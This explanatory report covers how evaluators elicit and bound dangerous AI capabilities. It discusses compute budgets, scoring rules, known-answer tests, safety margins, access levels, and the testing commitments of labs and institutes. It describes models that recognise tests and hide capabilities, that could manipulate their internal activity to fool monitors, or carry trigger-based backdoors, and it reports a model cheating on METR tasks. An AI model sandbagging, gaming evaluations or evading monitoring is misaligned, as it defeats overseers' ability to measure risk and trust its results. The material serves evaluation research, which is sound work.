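If a model solves 10% of hacking tasks before fine-tuning and 45% after, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had, taught it a new one, or done some of both. The two scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the 35-point gain came from each.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why careful design doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. If the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, the model may just learn the tasks. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Evaluators can reduce the overlap between the two sets, but then they may miss an ability that the model hides only on the test tasks. For example, if ten dangerous tasks are split into two sets of five, an ability that only one of the test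 tasks requires might stay hidden.

The main argument that the two uncertainties can be separated even here is that the amount of training needed to raise a score is evidence of whether the model already had the ability. According to Redwood Research, a model can probably stop underperforming after a few examples because it only has to drop a simple rule, just as a few examples can remove refusals. Learning to write working exploits should take far more. If one demonstration raises the score by 35 points, as happened with some password-locked models, the model probably already had the ability. This reasoning is weaker for skills that are easy to learn and for training runs with thousands of examples.

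A comparison model could also help. Suppose the evaluator gives the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability, and its score rises from 10% to 20%. If both models learn equally fast, training taught 10 of the 35 points and revealed the other 25. But a stronger model may well learn faster from the same examples, which would make the taught share larger, and the evaluator can't tell from the two models' scores how much faster it learns.

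Whether this matters depends on the threat. Redwood Research distinguishes elicitation that stands in for a human who might modify the model from elicitation that estimates what the model might do on its own after release. If the attacker can also fine-tune the model, θ* includes whatever the training teaches. If the threat is a user with only a chat window, or the model's own behaviour, counting skills the training taught would overstate the risk.

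### Models that recognise a test

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that every evaluation assumes behaviour during the test is informative about behaviour afterwards. A system that can recognise a test breaks this assumption. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions, and some smartphones speed up during common benchmarks. The argument doesn't require an AI model to have intentions or understanding, only to behave as if it were responding to the test.

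They start with a simple calculation for an AI coding assistant. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would do so in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests without writing insecure code, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

That conclusion depends on the system behaving the same way in every task. If every misaligned system could recognise the tests and write secure code in them, 1,000 passes would leave the chance of misalignment at 50%. If only one in ten could do this, the chance would fall to about 9%, and a million more passes would leave it there. The same arithmetic applies to a capability that a model might withhold during tests. A blind protocol also sets a minimum on the chance that a model is capable. A new scaffold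 could lower that minimum, but it may not help when a model withholds a capability, because the model could recognise the new test as well.

The two uncertainties can sometimes still be partly separated. In Kovařík and colleagues' formal model, a system that can't distinguish testing from deployment has to act the same way in both, so the tests become informative again. Redwood Research also suggests checking whether a model's scores depart from the trend set by earlier models, or whether it fails easy problems while solving hard ones. These checks make it easier to notice a model that underperforms on only a few tasks. If a model underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to correct it, since developers work hard to make models better at most tasks.

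These checks work less well for abilities that nobody knows how to predict. Redwood Research's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool monitoring tools. Evaluators have no trend or expected score to compare with. Known-answer tests don't help either if no one has ever elicited the ability, because the organisers would have no full score to measure recovery against. A model might also recognise the known-answer test.

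### Capability without a stated budget

If a model's performance keeps rising with its token budget, there is no single answer to how capable it is. It might solve 20% of tasks with a million tokens, 35% with ten million and 45% with a hundred million. Each figure is correct for its budget, so no experiment can show which one is the model's capability.

Unlimited data would not produce one value here because the question is incomplete, though this can look like a failure of identification. Once the evaluator states a class of users and their resources, θ* has a definite value, even if it may still be hard to measure. Ecologists make similar choices. Because birds move around, Rhinehart and colleagues had to define an occupied site, and they counted a site as occupied if the core of a bird's territory overlapped a circle of 100 metres around the observer. A wider circle would have raised the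 true occupancy rate even with the same number of birds.

Even with a stated budget, two groups with the same number of tokens may differ in skill, and the evaluator may not know how much either would spend. Further runs of the model can't reduce this uncertainty because it is about the users.

### Scoring rules

METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon are an extreme case of a result that depends on scoring. They were about 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

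When a model cheats, the tester doesn't find out whether it would have solved the task honestly. Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes the model would never have solved the task honestly, while counting every one as a success assumes it always would have. The lowest and highest figures therefore roughly mark the ends of the range for honest ability, and they differ by a factor of about 24. More runs with the same loopholes would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which is closest to the truth.

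Evaluators can collect the missing data by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, so the failure is specific to this test. Part of the disagreement is also about what to measure. Extracting hidden source code is a skill, and an evaluator worried about hacking may want to count it, but a company that wants a model to write software would not.

A biased judge causes a similar problem. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies a company that has to decide which language model should handle each type of work. If the judge adds five points to every answer from one model, the recorded scores are the same as if that model were five points better. Khosravi and Huo show that scoring a fresh random sample with the same judge can't separate the judge's bias from the model's quality, however large the sample. The company needs a different kind of data to separate them, such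 as the outcomes it cares about.

Correcting only one of two errors can make a decision worse. In records from a video service, Khosravi and Huo compared clicks, which served as the score, with likes, which served as the real outcome. Decisions based on the raw records lost 1.76 units of value. After a perfect correction for the way the service had assigned requests, the loss rose to 2.01, because the assignment bias had partly cancelled the bias in the clicks. The same could happen in AI evaluation. If a model can do 40% of tasks without cheating, but weak elicitation reveals only half of that and cheating adds 10 points, removing the cheating lowers the score from 30% to 20%, further from the true 40%.

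Some conclusions hold when the scoring rule changes. McFadyen and colleagues reached the same conclusions about longer runs and parallel attempts when they counted only the first or last answer.

### Decisions that don't need the answer

An evaluator who can't identify ψ may still be able to limit it. If y is 10% and d is somewhere between 0.25 and 1, then

ψ = y ÷ d

lies between 10% and 40%. If a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for a model that can do at least 50% of the tasks, this model is below the threshold whatever the value of d. If the threshold is 30%, the evidence doesn't determine the answer.

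Khosravi and Huo call a decision settled if one option is at least as good as every alternative in every case the evidence allows. To check this, they find the best option using the current estimates. They then construct the least favourable case for it by going as far as the evidence allows in lowering the estimated quality of everything it selects and raising that of everything else. If the option is still best, no other case the evidence allows can overturn it. For the capability threshold, the least favourable case for the claim that the model is safe is d = 0.25.

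The same check applies to the earlier release example. After one failed campaign, release was better than safeguards only if the detection rate was above 56%. A developer can release without learning the exact rate if they know it is between 60% and 95%, but not if they know only that it is between 30% and 90%.

In practice, few decisions may be settled despite the error. Khosravi and Huo tested 210 cases built from benchmark data, using the typical error they had measured between clicks and likes, and only one was settled. That error came from video recommendations, so it may not apply to language models, although their estimate of the error for judges on a large collection of chatbot comparisons was more than twice as large. Decisions could be settled despite more error when the company had a tight budget, because most alternatives were too expensive to consider. A safety policy with only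 a few possible actions might likewise be easier to settle than one with many, but this depends on how close the evidence is to a threshold.

The result also depends on the range the evaluator supplies. Khosravi and Huo warn that their method doesn't show that the true value lies inside that range, and that the method leaves out sampling error in the estimates. In the example above, if the 10% comes from 100 tasks, a 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%. Dividing 17% by 0.25 gives almost 70%, so even the 50% threshold is not yet settled. The evaluator needs roughly 670 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 12.5%, which puts the highest possible reach at 50%.

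More tasks are therefore useful up to that point. Beyond it, they do not help with the 50% threshold, because no likely result would change the decision. They stop helping with the 30% threshold once it is clear that the score is close to 10%. The range from 10% to 40% would remain even with infinitely many tasks.

Data of a different kind can still help. The model is below the 30% threshold only if d is above one third. Six recoveries in ten known-answer tests would show this with about 95% probability, if the method works as well on these tasks as on planted abilities. Evidence that d is below one third would instead show that the model is above the threshold. Khosravi and Huo similarly argue that when two cases lead to different choices, only evidence about the items on which those choices differ can resolve the disagreement.

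### Curves, margins and stand-ins

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over inference compute instead of a single score, stating the protocol, and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. The upper end of the curve indicates what well-funded groups could do, and the lower end indicates what people with few resources could do. If a model passes a danger threshold only above 20 million tokens, a reader can judge who could afford that. An evaluator can also draw a separate curve for each scoring rule. A curve makes the budget explicit, but if the scaffold suppresses an ability at every budget, the whole curve will be too low.

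With a safety margin, the developer acts before the measured score reaches the danger threshold, to allow for ability that the test missed. Redwood Research notes that elicitation then doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the margin covers what remains hidden. If the danger threshold is a reach of 30% and d is at least 0.25, the developer should act when the score reaches 30% × 0.25, or 7.5%. The drawback is that a model with a true reach of 10% and no hidden ability will also get safeguards. If known-answer tests raise the lowest plausible value of d to 0.5, the developer can wait until the score reaches 15%, and fewer harmless models will get safeguards.

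No margin is wide enough if d could be zero, since the score would then be zero for any reach. Margins also work badly when a single success is enough to cause harm. Redwood Research points out that training on a large set of tasks may leave a few rare failures in place, because they hardly affect the average. A margin that covers the average could then be too small for the one task where success would cause harm.

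The remaining option is to compare the testers' labour and skill with those of the users they stand in for, instead of estimating d. Redwood Research calls the testers a bounding adversary if they are at least as dangerous as those users. Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart allow this exception for misuse.

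A red team has to be compared with all the attackers together. Suppose a red team has a 50% chance of bringing out a capability and each of 20 hostile groups has a 10% chance. If the groups work independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The red team is much more likely to succeed than any single group, but less likely than the 20 groups combined.

The stand-in also has to keep up with new elicitation methods. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a team to match the whole machine-learning research community, which might keep improving a model for years after its weights became public. If the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test whenever elicitation methods improve and restrict access if the model has become more dangerous. A stand-in for a model acting on its own would have to be another version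 of the model that is at least as dangerous as the original. The testers could confirm that it was only by solving the elicitation problem that the stand-in was supposed to avoid.

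## How do laboratories and institutes decide how hard to try?

Testers have to decide how much elicitation to attempt before they know what they will find. Public institutes and AI developers have published guidance on this, but most of it leaves the amount of effort to the testers' judgement. An outsider can check whether a developer allowed 50 million tokens per task, or whether its testers had as much money and skill as a likely attacker, but would find it much harder to check whether the developer made a "significant" effort.

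### Checklists and testing tiers

AISI wrote an elicitation checklist so that its teams could reproduce and compare each other's experiments. Researchers first establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might raise its score. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. Unlike published successes alone, these records could show how often a further attempt improves the result, if the institute keeps them for long enough.

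The checklist sets out principles of good practice but doesn't specify how much work to do. Researchers are supposed to exhaust the useful prompting techniques, but they can always write another prompt, so they have no clear place to stop. AISI also uses elicitation to study different kinds of attacker, who vary in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A team could set its budget by matching its testers' skills and resources to those of one kind of attacker.

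In its first year, the AI Security Institute described a plan to match effort to risk. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing, which the institute called a work in progress.

| Tier | Methods | Testing time | When testers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days | As a first look at many areas |
| Standard | Manual elicitation tailored to the model, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in capability |
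| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly studies of human users | Several weeks | After a large jump in capability or worrying standard tests |

This plan saves money, but the expensive tiers can reveal a dangerous capability only in models that the light tier flags. Suppose the light tier flags 60% of the models that have a dangerous capability, and later tiers reveal it in 90% of those. The plan's overall detection rate is then 54%, and perfect later tiers would raise it only to 60%. If the testers also sent a random quarter of the unflagged models to the later tiers, and those tiers worked equally well on them, the rate would rise from 54% to 63%. The testers would also learn how often the light tier misses something. The institute listed this as an open question, along with how much tailored elicitation to do for each model.

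The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the UK, the US and Japan, has published the closest thing to a recommended split. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using two to five test items for exploration, typically 70–80% of the items for tuning the protocol, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

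The percentages apply to test items, not to money. Suppose a team has 100 items and uses 75 for tuning and 25 for the final score. If it tries ten settings once on each tuning item and then runs each final item five times, tuning takes 750 of the 875 runs, or 86%. With only two settings, tuning takes 55%. The small final set also makes the score less precise. With one run per item, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 20 points for 25 items and 10 points for 100.

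Neither this guidance nor the developers' policies described below specify how to divide an evaluation budget between testing the model and testing the elicitation method. The guidance also leaves open which work evaluators with few resources should do first.

### What developers promise

Of the three large American developers, Google comes closest to setting a point of comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to seeking "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute, so that its tests also cover the systems people will probably build with the model. This gives testers a target but no estimate of the work needed to reach it.

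Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than its own staff, so it may use its own progress in speeding up that research as evidence of what a model can do. In this case its researchers stand in for all other users, and they have a strong commercial reason to get the most out of the model.

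Effort also varies between versions of a model. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it may use lighter tests to confirm that the model is still below a danger threshold. Those tests could miss an increase in capability if the new version gains more from a better scaffold or a larger token budget than the old one did.

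In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds. It is more specific about attackers, and for novel chemical and biological weapons it considers teams with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. An evaluator could base a budget on that description.

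Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to find flaws. The goal is part of the company's plans for models that can automate research, and the company could measure its progress by comparing what the two groups find. The goal concerns safeguards, not hidden capabilities, but a similar comparison for elicitation would have testers compete with outside teams to raise a model's score.

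OpenAI relies more on how it interprets a result than on a promised level of effort. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises "appropriate" safety margins. It also reports having treated models as above a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

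OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold. A lower bound can't show this by itself. If a model scores 20% and the threshold is 50%, the developer still has to argue that elicitation missed less than 30 percentage points. The case for release therefore depends on the size of the margin, but the framework gives no figure for it.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework includes a rough plan for spreading effort. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, says OpenAI planned to run cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives". How well this works depends, as with AISI's tiers, on whether the cheap tests can show when the expensive ones are needed.

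The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) reports that the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant systemic risks. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Both requirements are principles rather than detailed rules. A state-of-the-art standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, but a developer and a regulator may disagree about what it currently requires.

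Vague promises are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

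These overall scores cover much more than elicitation, including governance and safeguards. They also measure written commitments, so a company could do more or less testing than its score suggests. The Google and Anthropic policies described above are newer than the study. But Stelling and colleagues complain that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word, and that applies equally to a promise of "appropriate" scaffolding.

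### What developers and researchers disclose

Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It supplemented those assessments with a separate report on the risk that the model might carry out sabotage.

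OpenAI responded to similar doubts by assuming that a capability might be present. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, based on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days. If a developer is ready to add safeguards on this basis, further elicitation may have little value for that decision. Elicitation becomes useful again if the developer wants evidence for relaxing the safeguards.

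Outside evaluators also disclose doubts about their results. METR disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated, and that it relied on what OpenAI told it about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These disclosures help readers judge how far to trust a result, even when the evaluator can't remove the doubt.

Academic papers often omit much more basic information. *Frontier Lag* examined 112,303 publication records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the evaluation took place. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Only 2.2% of abstracts did.

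The audit also compared the tested models with the best publicly available model at the time, using Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with a score on the index. Part of the larger figure may come from the auditors' estimates of missing dates, but researchers who report dates may also be more likely to test newer models.

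These figures describe reporting and the choice of models, so they don't measure how much the scores would have risen with better elicitation. To show how the losses from several weak settings could add up, *Frontier Lag* gives an example in which each of nine settings preserves 90% of a model's performance. If the losses were independent, 39% of the performance would remain. In practice, settings interact, and a strong one can partly make up for a weak one. But if a paper doesn't report its settings, nobody can estimate the loss.

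### Limited access and short test windows

Outside evaluators often can't try as hard as they would like, because the developer controls their access to the model and the time they have with it. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make these conditions easier to discuss.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a new model with low systemic risk |
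| AL2 | Grey-box: limited internal data, such as output probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Evaluators with black-box access can still learn a lot if the developer gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Reading the model's written reasoning can help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But they can't fine-tune the model, and in some known-answer tests fine-tuning was the only method that recovered a hidden ability. A detection rate measured with fine-tuning therefore may not hold under AL1.

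Time limits also restrict which methods evaluators can use. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AISI's early schedule, that was enough for light automated tests but not for standard testing, which took one to two weeks, although its teams may have become faster since. METR had hoped to fit its elicitation process into a month. Charnock and colleagues found that test windows range from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

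Poor access can make a test useless for a decision. In the earlier release example, a failed campaign could justify release only if its detection rate was above 56%. If black-box access and a short window lower the rate from 70% to 50%, the developer should add safeguards whatever the campaign finds. More runs under the same protocol would help only if they raised the rate above 56%. It would be better to negotiate for fine-tuning access or another week.

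Developers have reasons to limit access. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn how to get around them, and output probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a longer test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, a dedicated contact person and interfaces that allow deeper tests without exposing the model's weights. They acknowledge that some privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

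### Fixing the split in advance

If evaluators write down a spending plan before they see any results, others can check whether they followed it. This practice, called pre-registration, is common in medicine and psychology. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations too. In its version, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing.

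Carro and colleagues provide a protocol in which the evaluation team defines its goals, designs the evaluation and registers a plan before running it. The team can change the plan but must record and justify any changes. The researchers' main concern is selective reporting, since a company selling an AI system has reason to publish only favorable results.

When a model is tested for dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to release it has an incentive to stop elicitation while the score is still below the danger threshold. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell that this has happened. With a registered plan, the outsider could see, for example, that the developer had planned to try fine-tuning but skipped it.

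Elicitation is hard to plan in detail because testers learn what to fix by watching the model fail, but they can register rules for spending the budget. For example, a team might commit to completing ten known-answer tests before the model arrives, abandoning a protocol after 300 failed runs, and keeping a tenth of the money to repeat any success on new tasks. It could also specify how pilot results will affect the rest of the spending. The team could then write new prompts and repair its scaffold without changing the split to suit the results.

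A pre-registered plan can still be too modest. A team that promises one day of prompting and spends one day on it has followed its plan, even if it learned very little. Someone who understands elicitation still has to review the plan while there is time to change it.

### A mandated minimum of effort

A legal minimum could stop developers from promising too little, which they may be tempted to do because other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. It would also keep a careful company from losing time to a rival that tests less, and strengthen outside evaluators' position when they ask for access.

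Even a developer with a detailed policy can miss basic steps. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out simple techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. The company believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such omissions systematically. A mandatory list of basic techniques might have prevented these omissions.

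Existing law may reward vague promises. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises 50 million tokens per task takes more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate effort", because a regulator can check the specific figure. A minimum level of testing effort that applied to every large developer would reduce the advantage of being vague.

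One argument against a legal minimum is that effort is hard to measure, since a developer could meet a requirement for hours or tokens with a thousand poor attempts. A fixed token budget would also become outdated, and a budget of 10 million tokens would already miss every success on AISI's long cyber range. Companies might also treat the minimum as enough and cut the extra work they do now.

Rigid rules can make elicitation worse. Anthropic disclosed in its 2024 review that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The company said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A law that specified how often to test without allowing enough time could also lead to rushed elicitation.

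A uniform minimum would also sometimes waste money. A developer that already assumes a model is dangerous and applies full safeguards may gain nothing from weeks of further elicitation. A small update to a weak model may not justify the same effort as a new frontier model. Anthropic makes the related argument that regulation in general should not burden smaller developers unnecessarily.

Most of these objections apply to requiring a fixed number of hours or tokens. Regulators could instead require evidence about the elicitation method, such as results from known-answer tests, scores at a range of token budgets and, for models above a certain level of capability, an attempt at fine-tuning. They could exempt developers that assume the capability is present and apply the corresponding safeguards. Developers could then choose their own methods, but regulators would need technical staff to update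 the requirements and notice when developers had tuned their methods to pass the known-answer tests.
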